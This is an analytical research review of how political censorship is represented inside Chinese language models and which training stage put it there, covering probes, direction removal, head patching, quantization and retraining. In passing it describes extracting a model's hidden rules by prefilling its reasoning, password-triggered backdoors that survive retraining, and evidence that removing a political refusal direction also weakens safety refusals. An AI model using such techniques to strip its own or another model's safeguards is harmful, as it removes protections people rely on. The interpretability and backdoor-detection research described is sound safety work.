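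Only 15 of the model's 560 weight matrices have this problem, and Qin restored nearly all the lost accuracy by giving smaller groups of weights in those matrices their own rounding steps. Unusually coarse rounding could explain why R1-1776's refusals returned at 8 bits when unlearned knowledge did not. This is an inference, because Qin did not test Llama 3.3, from which R1-1776-70B descends, and Rager and colleagues do not name the 8-bit method they used. If coarse rounding was the cause, the compressed model should also have got worse at unrelated tasks such as mathematics, but they report no scores for these.

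Two fairly inexpensive experiments could distinguish between the explanations. DeepSeek's distilled Llama and Perplexity's retrained version are both public, so a researcher could round both to 8 bits and count the weights that become identical. If nearly all of them do, rounding mostly erased the retraining. The second experiment would add random noise as large as the rounding error to the 16-bit R1-1776. If the refusals return, the new behavior was fragile enough to be lost without restoring the old weights.

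Nobody appears to have published either experiment, although someone replying to the forum post asked to see how far the retraining had moved the weights. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the original finding either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that DeepSeek's distilled Llama was considered for study but dropped because it stated far fewer falsehoods than R1. Others have already published quantized copies of the 671-billion-weight R1-1776 that could be used for a test.

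## Depth in the network: where the behavior is computed

The refusals that returned in the compressed R1-1776 came from something that Perplexity's retraining had left in the network. How much retraining leaves behind should depend on how the network produces the censored answers. The depth of the censorship mechanism has two aspects, entanglement and spread. Entanglement is how much the mechanism shares parts of the network with the model's knowledge, so that disabling it also damages that knowledge. Spread is how many parts of the network carry the mechanism. The mechanism is shallow if only a few parts carry it and a developer can disable them without the model losing any facts.

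A behavior computed deep in the network can still be easy to remove by retraining. If a hundred parts of the network all respond to one internal signal, a small change to that signal can deactivate them all without altering any of them.

### Detection, routing and output

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides how a model produces a censored answer into three stages. In detection, the model's activations distinguish sensitive questions from others. Routing is the learned process that connects what the model has detected to a way of responding. Output is the response, which may be a refusal, a state-aligned answer, an evasion or the facts. Frank infers routing from experiments that change a model's responses and doesn't identify it with any particular component.

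Models that detect the same thing can respond very differently. The activations of four small models all separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones, but their answers varied widely. Human reviewers classified 32 Chinese-language responses from each model, sometimes giving a response more than one label. They found propaganda in 94 percent of the responses from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 78 percent of those from a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1. They labeled 88 percent of the responses from Z.ai's GLM-4-9B accurate, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

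The language of a question can also change the response. GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from Z.ai, answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused three or four of 16 in Chinese (the paper gives both figures). The model evidently had at least some of the facts it withheld in Chinese, which fits evidence from Casademunt and colleagues that censored models keep much of the relevant knowledge. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models can classify requests they refuse to act on.

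### Why a perfect probe proves little

Researchers often study detection with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. Frank wrote 24 questions on topics sensitive in China and paired each with a control question on another subject. For each question, Frank recorded the activations at the last token, which in Qwen3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe gives every number in the list a weight:

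$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here *X* holds the activations for all 48 questions, *y* marks which ones are sensitive, and *λ* is a constant that keeps the weights small. To classify a question, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

The probes classified all 48 questions correctly in all nine models Frank tested, at every layer examined. But probes separated questions about food from questions about technology just as perfectly, and in Qwen3-8B they also reached 100 percent from the third layer onward when Frank shuffled the labels at random. The perfect scores therefore don't show that the models contain a special detector for Chinese politics.

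A linear probe fitted to 48 questions in a space of 4,096 dimensions will almost always classify those same questions correctly. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Similarly, a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can produce every one of the roughly 281 trillion ways to assign two labels to 48 points.

For a better test, Frank fitted probes on five of six sensitive topics and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8 and 100 percent, while probes fitted to shuffled labels did no better than chance on new questions. The models therefore represent something that the sensitive topics have in common.

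The probe may partly be detecting China as a topic. Frank's control questions were about subjects outside Chinese politics, so a probe that had only learned to recognize questions about China could also pass. Harmless questions about Chinese cooking or geography would have been a useful extra control. In a later test of 17 prompts, the same keyword produced different scores depending on the wording around it. This suggests that the models detect more than a name, but the set was very small.

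Even genuine detection does not imply censorship. Phi-4-mini scored 99 percent on the held-out topics, although Microsoft had no reason to train it to protect the Chinese government. To find out how deeply a developer embedded political control, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

### Removing the political direction

Frank did this with a form of direction removal. The political direction *v* is the average difference between a model's activations on sensitive questions and on their controls. The edit then changes each activation *h* as follows:

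$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

With *α* = 1, this is the direction removal that Lin used on Qwen2. Frank used *α* values from 2 to 20 in the main series of tests on Qwen3-8B. If an activation's component along *v* is 3, *α* = 1 changes it to 0, while *α* = 8 changes it to −21, which pushes the model far in the opposite direction.

Frank tried this on four models: GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The paper concludes that once the direction was removed, Qwen3-8B invented events, while the other three answered accurately. The table's first two columns of figures pool the results for those three.

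| Human label | Other models, unchanged (32 responses) | Other models, after the edit (32 responses) | Qwen3-8B, after the edit (96 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Evasive in line with the official account | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Wrong event | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| All confabulated answers | 15.6% | 12.5% | 72% (figure from the text) |

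After the edit, three quarters of the pooled responses were accurate or partly factual, compared with 62.5 percent for the unchanged models. Accurate responses rose only from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. Differences this small could easily be chance.

The edit also had little censorship to remove, since the models rarely refused before it. On a separate set of 48 prompts, the unedited distilled R1 model refused 2, Phi-4-mini 3 and GLM-4-9B 5. Phi-4-mini presumably had no Chinese political censorship. The results of the edit show that it did not destroy the models' knowledge, which is useful evidence against entanglement, but they are much weaker evidence that it removed censorship.

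Frank checked whether any disturbance of the activations would have the same effect by editing a sentiment direction, a formality direction, and a random direction. In Qwen3-8B, which refused 23.6 percent of 72 prompts, none of these edits changed the refusal rate by more than 2.8 points. The check is less convincing for Phi-4-mini, which originally refused only 3 of 48 prompts, because editing the sentiment direction at one layer changed the result on 4.

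The political direction depended heavily on the questions Frank used to calculate it. A direction based only on Tiananmen questions reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that topic from about 100 percent to zero. A direction based on eight topics reduced its refusals across a broad set of prompts only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. Qwen3-8B may therefore use several topic-specific mechanisms that share some parts. If a single mechanism controlled all political refusals, the eight-topic direction should have captured it at least as well as the Tiananmen direction did.

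Frank had also used half of the Tiananmen questions in that test to choose the strength of the edit. Frank therefore repeated the experiment with separate questions, but Qwen3-8B refused none of the new test questions even before the edit, so the repeat can't confirm that the edit removes refusals.

### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

After the edit, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticize the party. Frank reports that 72 percent of responses had a wrong event or date. In the paper's breakdown, 39 percent had wrong events and 20 percent had wrong dates, which add up to 59 percent. The larger figure probably also includes the 14 percent of answers that drifted off topic into vague filler. The three rounded percentages add up to 73,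 but counts of 37, 19 and 13 out of 96 responses would produce all three and a total of 72 percent.

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's knowledge of these events is entangled with its censorship of them. On this account, the signal that marks a question as sensitive also helps the model identify the event, so erasing the signal removes the knowledge along with the censorship. If so, a developer could not easily decensor Qwen3-8B without teaching it some history again.

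A simpler explanation is that the edit removed information about the question's subject along with the censorship. Frank's sensitive questions differed from the control questions in both subject and sensitivity, so the direction between them must include some information about the subject. Pushing the activations hard in the opposite direction would leave the model unable to identify which event the user had asked about, whether or not Alibaba had trained it to censor that event. The 96 responses came from tests at several edit strengths, and 19 percent of them were incoherent, a sign that some of the edits were too strong.

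Other experiments on the same model favor this explanation. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the activations of Qwen3-8B with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a system to break both models' activations into many simpler components, called features, with some features reserved for each model. One feature reserved for Qwen responded to Chinese government narratives and politically sensitive topics.

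Without intervention, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made the model produce propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. The researchers repeated this at different strengths on 30 prompts and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rate the responses. Alignment with the government's positions rose and fell with the feature's strength, while the answers stayed coherent. The same feature direction had almost no effect in Llama.

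The ratings covered political alignment and coherence but not accuracy, so the claim that the answers became more truthful is supported only by the published examples. Still, the model could not have given such an answer if it had lost its knowledge of Tiananmen along with the control. Evidently, the facts and the control can be separated in Qwen3-8B with a more precise tool than an average difference between two sets of questions.

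Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Frank subtracted a fixed amount of the political direction from Qwen3-8B's activations instead of multiplying the part already there. As that amount increased, the model went from refusing all eight Tiananmen prompts to refusing none. Three language models acting as judges classified the responses under the strongest edits as direct factual answers, but human reviewers checked only how well the judges recognized refusals. The wrong events in the first study therefore seem to reflect the edit more than how Alibaba built the control.

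Decensoring could also damage a model's safety training if the political direction overlapped with the direction for refusing harmful requests. In the earlier study, Frank measured this overlap as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine stayed below 0.1 in Qwen3-8B and in the distilled R1 model. In GLM-4-9B, it reached 0.93 in the early layers with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set.

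Behaviors with perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also weakened its political censorship, though 35 percent of its responses were still refusals and none was fully accurate. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that steering two smaller Qwen models away from political refusals made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The two kinds of refusal may start from different signals and later use some of the same parts of the network.

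### A small trigger and many later parts

*How Alignment Routes* also looks for the individual parts of the model that control the behavior. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Frank narrowed Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads to ten candidates, then swapped each candidate's activations between a sensitive question and its control question.

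The test measures how unlikely the model finds the opening of an ordinary reply. Let ℓ(*s*) be that value after the sensitive question and ℓ(*c*) the value after the control. If ℓ(*s*; *k*←*c*) is the value after the sensitive question when head *k* has the activations it had on the control, then the head's share of the difference is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,k \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

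If the two questions differ by 2.00 and the swap reduces the gap to 1.98, the head accounts for 1 percent of it. The strongest candidate for a trigger, a head in layer 17, accounted for 1.13 percent. Moving its activations from the sensitive question into the control had the opposite effect, equal to 0.34 percent of the gap. None of 10,000 random rearrangements of the data produced a combined effect as large, so the result is probably real, though small.

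Other heads in layers 22 and 23 seem to amplify the signal. When Frank disabled the trigger, the measured contribution to refusal fell for five of six later heads. In a smaller check, disabling the trigger reduced the contribution by about 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for disabling random heads at similar depths. The feed-forward blocks contributed about 23 percent of the total on a varied set of questions and about 61 percent on questions about a single topic.

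Censorship in Qwen3-8B therefore appears to be controlled by many parts of the network, with no single head responsible for most of it. But the test doesn't completely isolate censorship. The ordinary reply came from the control question, so for a question about Tiananmen Square it might be the start of an answer about the Berlin Wall, which would be unlikely even in an uncensored model. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, including all 8 about Tiananmen, so most of the data come from questions it did not refuse. Many of its responses to those questions were accurate.

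The evidence that refusal is spread across the network is clearer for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, though Frank tested it on harmful requests rather than political ones. Human reviewers found that the model refused all 33 requests normally, 32 when Frank weakened the main trigger head, and only 8 when Frank weakened ten heads in different layers. The model evidently has enough backup parts to keep refusing most harmful requests when one is weakened.

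A control spread across many parts of a network can still be easy to switch off if all those parts depend on the same early signal. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for sensitive questions forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the trigger, and changing the activations there was enough to end the Tiananmen refusals. The earlier study found a similar pattern in all four models. Edits worked best in layers 10 to 18 and less well after that, perhaps because the response is already determined by then. The study's exact layer numbers may be unreliable, because it lists Qwen3.5-9B as having 16 layers but reports its best probe at layer 24.

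The signal may also differ by topic. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a general feature and separate ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and China's lending to poorer countries. The general feature appeared in every training run, but the narrower ones appeared in only some. The topic-specific features fit Frank's result that a direction based on one topic worked far better on that topic than a general direction did across many.

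### Fewer refusals and more slant

Most of these experiments study refusals, but newer models rely on them less. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to four Qwen models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure propaganda that denies established facts). The average score leaves out refusals.

| Model | Release | Refusals (of 16) | Average slant |
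|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose between the first two generations, then fell to zero in the third, while the slant rose to the maximum. A test that counted only refusals would rank the Qwen3.5 models as the least censored of the four. All of them scored about 1 on matched questions about Western countries, such as the Kent State shootings, so they don't defend every government in this way.

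With only 16 questions, a model that refuses 17 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of refusing none. Gemini also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as resembling refusals. A small sample was misleading in Frank's larger survey of 46 models, too. Moonshot's Kimi K2 first appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones, but the difference shrank to 9 points when Frank increased the number of prompts per group from 8 to 32.

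The scores also come from a single judge, Gemini. In a separate set of 96 responses, Gemini labeled 43 as evasive in line with the official account, but the human reviewer agreed on only 14 and considered about half of the rest partly factual. Frank did not check the scores of 5 against human judgment, so the rise from 4.33 to 5.00 could partly reflect Gemini's tendency to see political framing in incomplete answers. The high level of slant is better supported than the increase, because human reviewers found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers.

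Other research also suggests a move toward slanted answers. Yang and colleagues found that newer Qwen models refuse less and slant more. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes how its researchers got a Chinese model to list its own rules by writing the start of its reasoning trace. The rules included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding any negative statements. The model may have invented them, but they describe slanted answers rather than refusals.

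Qwen3.8 Max, a newer and more powerful model, still refused all 370 English requests in two of the groups that Liu and colleagues tested. These requests asked for help with an activity rather than for facts. The models they tested deflected in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Alibaba may have replaced refusals with slant mainly for factual questions.

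The control for slanted answers is probably also deeper in the network. A refusal requires one decision, while a slanted answer requires the model to keep choosing which facts to mention and how to describe them. But the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found show that a single signal can influence all these choices. The experiments on individual heads measured only refusals, so they don't show how many parts of the network produce a slanted answer.

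### What this predicts for retraining

If the control mostly works by routing, retraining has to change what the model does after it recognizes a sensitive question. Fine-tuning could do this by weakening the early signal, by changing how a few heads respond to it, or by making small changes throughout the network. The first two would require little training, which is consistent with how little several developers have needed to decensor Chinese models.

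Such a retrain could leave the later parts of the control intact but with nothing to activate them. Refusals would then return if something restored enough of the signal. This might be why compression brought back refusals in the smaller R1-1776, though no one has tested it. A researcher could run Perplexity's model and DeepSeek's distilled Llama on the same question, then copy activations from the middle layers of DeepSeek's model into Perplexity's. If Perplexity's model began to refuse, the later parts of the old control would still be working. The experiment is practical because the two models have the same architecture.

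Given the topic-specific results, retraining on Tiananmen and Taiwan should weaken the signal that all sensitive topics share but might leave narrower mechanisms for Tibet or labor protests intact. A dataset with wide coverage, like Perplexity's 300 topics, would therefore be better than one with many examples on a few famous subjects. For the same reason, a developer should retrain in every language the model will use. GLM-Z1-9B, for example, can answer a question in English and refuse the same question in Chinese.

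Retraining aimed only at refusals would probably fail on the newest Qwen models, because they already answer politically sensitive questions, but with a slant. The training examples have to replace those slanted answers with factual ones.

### From 8 billion weights to 671 billion

None of these experiments used the full R1. The model called DeepSeek-R1 in Frank's papers is a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Its propaganda in Chinese may therefore come as much from the training Alibaba gave Qwen as from DeepSeek's.

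The larger models in *How Alignment Routes* already differ from the smaller ones. Frank weakened the most influential head in each model and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an ordinary reply became. A value of 1.0 means the probability of each token rose by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and 0.1 means it rose by about 10 percent. The table also shows how far through the network the swapping test's best candidate is.

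| Family | Sizes compared (billions of weights) | Effect of the top head | Position of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 | 1.015 and 0.129 | 50% and 90% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8 and 14 | 1.422 and 0.083 | 33% and 79% |
| Qwen3 | 8 and 32 | 0.137 and 0.105 | 47% and 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 and 72 | 0.906 and 0.016 | 89% and 99% |

The top head had less effect in the larger model of every pair, although the difference in Qwen3 was slight. The simplest interpretation is that larger models spread the behavior over more parts. Alternatively, Frank's method, which was developed on small models, may be worse at finding the important heads in larger ones. Frank leaves open what happens beyond 72 billion weights, and R1 is more than nine times that size.

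R1 also differs in design from the models in the table, which use all their weights for every token. R1 is divided into experts and uses only some of them for each token. If questions about Chinese politics activate different experts from questions about mathematics, part of the control might be concentrated in weights that other subjects rarely use, which would make it easier to remove without side effects. But the control could equally be spread over so many experts that a small retrain would miss some.

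The best evidence that the small-model results might carry over comes from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which is also a mixture-of-experts model and activates only about 3 billion of its 80 billion weights at a time. Steering sharply reduced its political refusals. In an example from García-Ferrero and colleagues, the original model refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system, while the steered model gave a balanced answer that was neither propaganda nor an attack on China. This is only one example, but it suggests that a single direction can still control censorship separately from factual knowledge in a model ten times the size of Qwen3-8B.

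R1 may not behave the same way, because it usually censors with an empty reasoning trace and a state-aligned answer instead of a refusal. An experiment on R1 would therefore have to find what causes it to skip the reasoning, what causes it to give the official account, and whether the same signal causes both. Anyone with enough hardware could run this experiment, because the weights are published.

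## Depth in training: which stage put the controls there

A control's depth in training is how early in training it entered the model. A control that came from the pretraining text is deeper than one that came from the last round of reinforcement learning. A developer can avoid a control that came from post-training by starting from the base model, but the base model already has any control that came from pretraining.

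The stage at which a control entered training does not determine how hard it is to remove. Suppose a company pretrains a model on British text, so that it writes "colour". A few hundred examples of American spelling would probably end the habit, and the model would forget nothing about colors. If a company instead fine-tunes a pretrained model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a secret password, that habit may be much harder to remove, even though it entered last. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, note that such backdoors have survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training. The stage also does not determine how entangled a control is with the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on false dates for the 1989 protests could damage its knowledge of the real ones, even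 though the control entered late.

### From a successful retrain to a training stage

Decensored models seem to offer a simple way to identify the stage. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer fine-tunes a censored model on factual answers, and the model then states facts it used to withhold.
2. The fine-tuning only brought out these facts, so the model had learned them in pretraining.
3. Pretraining that taught the model the facts did not also teach it to withhold or distort them.
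4. The control therefore entered in post-training.

The second step can't be relied on in general, because fine-tuning can also teach facts, as Sanchez's small module showed. Models that nobody has retrained provide better evidence. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Qwen3-32B, as Alibaba released it, mentioned 44.9 percent of the reference facts, compared with 82.0 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Alibaba could in theory have taught the model those facts in post-training, but it had little reason to teach what it wanted the model to withhold.

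Some facts may never have been in the model's training data. Chinese rules limit illegal content in training text. Pan and Xu quote an official report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which says the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. If a retrain supplies facts that such filtering removed, its success is not evidence about the effects of post-training.

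The third step is the weakest. Pretraining data includes millions of conflicting documents. A model can learn from English newspapers that troops killed protesters in Beijing and from Chinese state media that the government restored order, then repeat whichever account is more likely to follow the prompt. In that case, it would have learned both the facts and the slant in pretraining.

Pretraining text can also contain the output of censored chatbots. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used its finished Qwen2 assistants to filter and balance the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, and to write some of it. If those assistants rejected political documents or wrote slanted ones, a control from Qwen2's post-training could have passed into Qwen2.5's pretraining. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a Qwen2.5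 base model can't be assumed to be free of the effects of post-training.

### What censored text does to a model

State-approved writing is common in the Chinese text that developers collect from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched 189 million Chinese documents from a public training dataset for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64 percent of all documents and in 3 to 24 percent of those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in the data. The problem may be worse in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media supplies 17.8 percent of web data in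 Uyghur.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for the effects of such text in seven Western models, whose developers had no obvious reason to protect the Chinese government. They compared the models' answers in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, with their answers in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Converting a question from one script to the other keeps its words and grammar, so a difference between the answers may reflect differences in the text the model was trained on in each script.

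The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including banned keywords and 500 political prisoners. As a control, they also asked about 491 ordinary nouns. They asked every question ten times and repeated the test with English questions that requested an answer in one of the two scripts.

In one example, ChatGPT's simplified-character answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its traditional-character answer described mass detention camps and forced indoctrination.

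Ahmed and colleagues built CensorshipDetector to measure such differences. They trained this classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. Because it might only learn the encyclopedias' house styles, they also tested it on news. It correctly labeled 93 percent of Chinese state media articles and 87 percent of articles from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, or 91 percent overall.

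The table shows where the detector labeled significantly more answers as censored in simplified than in traditional characters. A difference caused by censored text should appear for the sensitive subjects but not for the ordinary nouns.

| Model | Chinese questions, sensitive subjects | Chinese questions, ordinary nouns | English questions, sensitive subjects | English questions, ordinary nouns |
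|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | Yes | No |

The expected pattern appeared for GPT-4o and both Gemini models when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they were in English, but that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and one such result in 14 tests could easily be chance. For Llama 3.2, the detector found the same difference for random nouns, which suggests a general difference between the scripts.

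Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all seven models show censorship bias, because they count evidence from any of four measures. One of these is a significant difference in refusals in either direction. Together, the models refused 9,835 times when questions were in traditional Chinese characters and 7,850 times when they were in simplified ones, the opposite of what we would expect from mainland censorship. The measure of opinion supports their conclusion better. Answers in simplified characters were more neutral in six of the seven models, though the difference was significant in only four.

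The study can't establish the cause, as its authors acknowledge, because the developers have not published their training data. Waight and colleagues tested the cause directly by continuing the pretraining of copies of the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave each model the same standard post-training in English.

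After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the unmodified model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the unmodified model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web text still called it an autocracy.

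This result contradicts the third step of the argument, because it shows that pretraining can produce a slant that ordinary post-training does not necessarily remove. The effect was probably larger in this experiment than it would be in a normal model, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese and was trained on the scripted news at the very end of pretraining. The post-training was also entirely in English, so it did little to change how the model answered in Chinese.

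Neither study shows that pretraining text causes refusals on the scale seen in Chinese models. When Pan and Xu asked their 145 political questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 percent, DeepSeek 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese text were partly responsible, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the refusals were not a general weakness of the Chinese models.

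Pan and Xu also found that ChatGLM, released before China's rules for AI services took effect in August 2023, refused only 10 percent of the questions. The absence of those rules may explain the low rate, though ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. The rules cover both training text and answers, so the comparison can't show which training stage introduced the controls.

### Base or assistant in the activation test

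A more direct method is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Haselhorst and colleagues do this with a technique for finding hidden behavior in a suspect model. They take a second model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

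$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *h*ₗ is a model's activation in layer *l* at the end of the prompt. After the fine-tuning, the two models should process a question about baking a cake in nearly the same way. If the suspect has a special response to some rare subject, the anchor will not have learned it, so the difference on that subject should be large.

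The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest difference, between 3.6 and 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on the measure. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model older than R1, the figure was only 0.85 or 1.76. In the same comparison between Llama 2's base model and its assistant, the Chinese topics scored below average, so turning a base model into an assistant does not always produce the Qwen result.

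Which training stage this points to depends on which Qwen model was the suspect, and the paper's descriptions conflict. One part of the appendix, headed "base models", describes both Chinese suspects as pretrained models without instruction training, in which case a large difference would point to pretraining. But according to the same passage, the researchers trained the base model to reproduce the assistant's activations, and the detailed results list the assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the suspect. The discussion of limitations also attributes the difference to post-training. The most consistent reading is that the assistant was the suspect and the base model the anchor, so the signal comes from something Alibaba added in post-training.

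The DeepSeek test is harder to interpret. Only the base model is named, not the model it was paired with. The signal would point to pretraining if the base model was the suspect and to post-training if it was the anchor, but the signal is too weak to support either conclusion.

Even on the clear reading, the Qwen result is evidence that post-training added something, but it doesn't rule out a control from pretraining, because the method detects only differences between the base model and the assistant. If the base model had already learned a slant and the assistant had kept it, both would process the question in the same way and the score would be low. Haselhorst and colleagues also caution that the test can't establish whether Alibaba intended the change.

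### Neither a mask nor an essence

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (not Leonard Lin, who decensored Qwen2) uses R1 as a case study in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. He sees R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned, with the app's filters added on top. He rejects both the view that it is a "thin detachable mask on a neutral core" and the view that it is an unchangeable essence of the model.

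Lin argues that the censorship is not a mask over a neutral core, because pretraining text has its own omissions and norms. He argues that it is not the model's essence either, because outsiders have changed R1's political behavior without training a new model from scratch. Both points are sound, but they leave many possibilities between the two extremes. Lin attributes the censorship in the weights mainly to post-training but reports no experiment that tests this.

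The best evidence for a shallower reading comes from R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. V3 censored only about 13 percent of the questions that Naseh and colleagues had chosen because R1 censored them, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference. Its size is less certain, since Perplexity's test put the two models much closer together. (Naseh and colleagues also write that the censorship is in R1's "base model", but they mean the version people can download, which has been through post-training.)

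The distilled models skipped R1's fourth training stage, general reinforcement learning, and censored almost none of the same questions in English. This suggests that the censorship came from the fourth stage. In that stage, a safety model scored R1's reasoning traces as well as its answers. An empty trace would have contained nothing for that model to mark as unsafe, which might be one reason R1 skips its reasoning on these subjects.

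The fourth stage is unlikely to be the only source, though. The distilled Llama also refuses some political requests with an empty trace, a pattern it probably learned from the third-stage samples.

The evidence that the controls come from pretraining is mostly slanted answers in Chinese. China Media Project found R1-1776's Chinese answers largely unchanged after Perplexity's retraining. Waight and colleagues show that pretraining on scripted news can produce this kind of slant and that the slant is strongest in Chinese. Even if a developer removed everything DeepSeek added in post-training, the model might therefore still favor the Chinese government when answering in Chinese. The same would be true, to a lesser degree, of some American models. But the slant in R1-1776 could equally be left over from DeepSeek's post-training, if Perplexity used few Chinese examples in its retraining.

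R1's refusals and template answers very probably came from post-training, since models built on the same base or trained on the same kind of web text produce far fewer of them. It is still unclear where the subtler slant and omissions in its Chinese answers came from.

### Retraining experiments that would separate the stages

The most useful experiment would apply the same fine-tuning data to a Chinese base model, the assistant made from it, and an American base model of similar size. The data should contain no Chinese politics, and no Chinese chatbot should have written the answers. Researchers would then ask all three about sensitive topics in Chinese and in English. Suppose they got these results in Chinese:

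| Starting model | Slanted answers after the same fine-tuning (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| American base model | 5% |
| Chinese base model | 15% |
| Chinese assistant | 60% |

The 10-point difference between the base models would estimate what the Chinese developer's pretraining contributed. The 45-point difference between the Chinese base model and the assistant would be a minimum estimate of what post-training contributed, because the new fine-tuning might already have weakened the assistant's controls. If the Chinese base model had instead scored 55 percent, most of the control would have come from pretraining.

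Leonard Lin's impression of Dolphin Qwen2, an assistant built from Alibaba's base model, supports the first outcome, but he reported no measurements. Testing Qwen3-8B first would cost little, and a well-funded laboratory could repeat the test with DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1.

Both pretraining and post-training may contribute to the controls. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* measured how often a hint, such as a suggested answer, made base models and their assistant versions change their answers to identical prompts. Four of the five base models did so only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their assistant versions. Yet the internal direction associated with this behavior was already weakly present in the base models, and post-training made it three to five times stronger. If political control develops in the same way, a base model could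 seem uncensored but already contain a weak form of the control.

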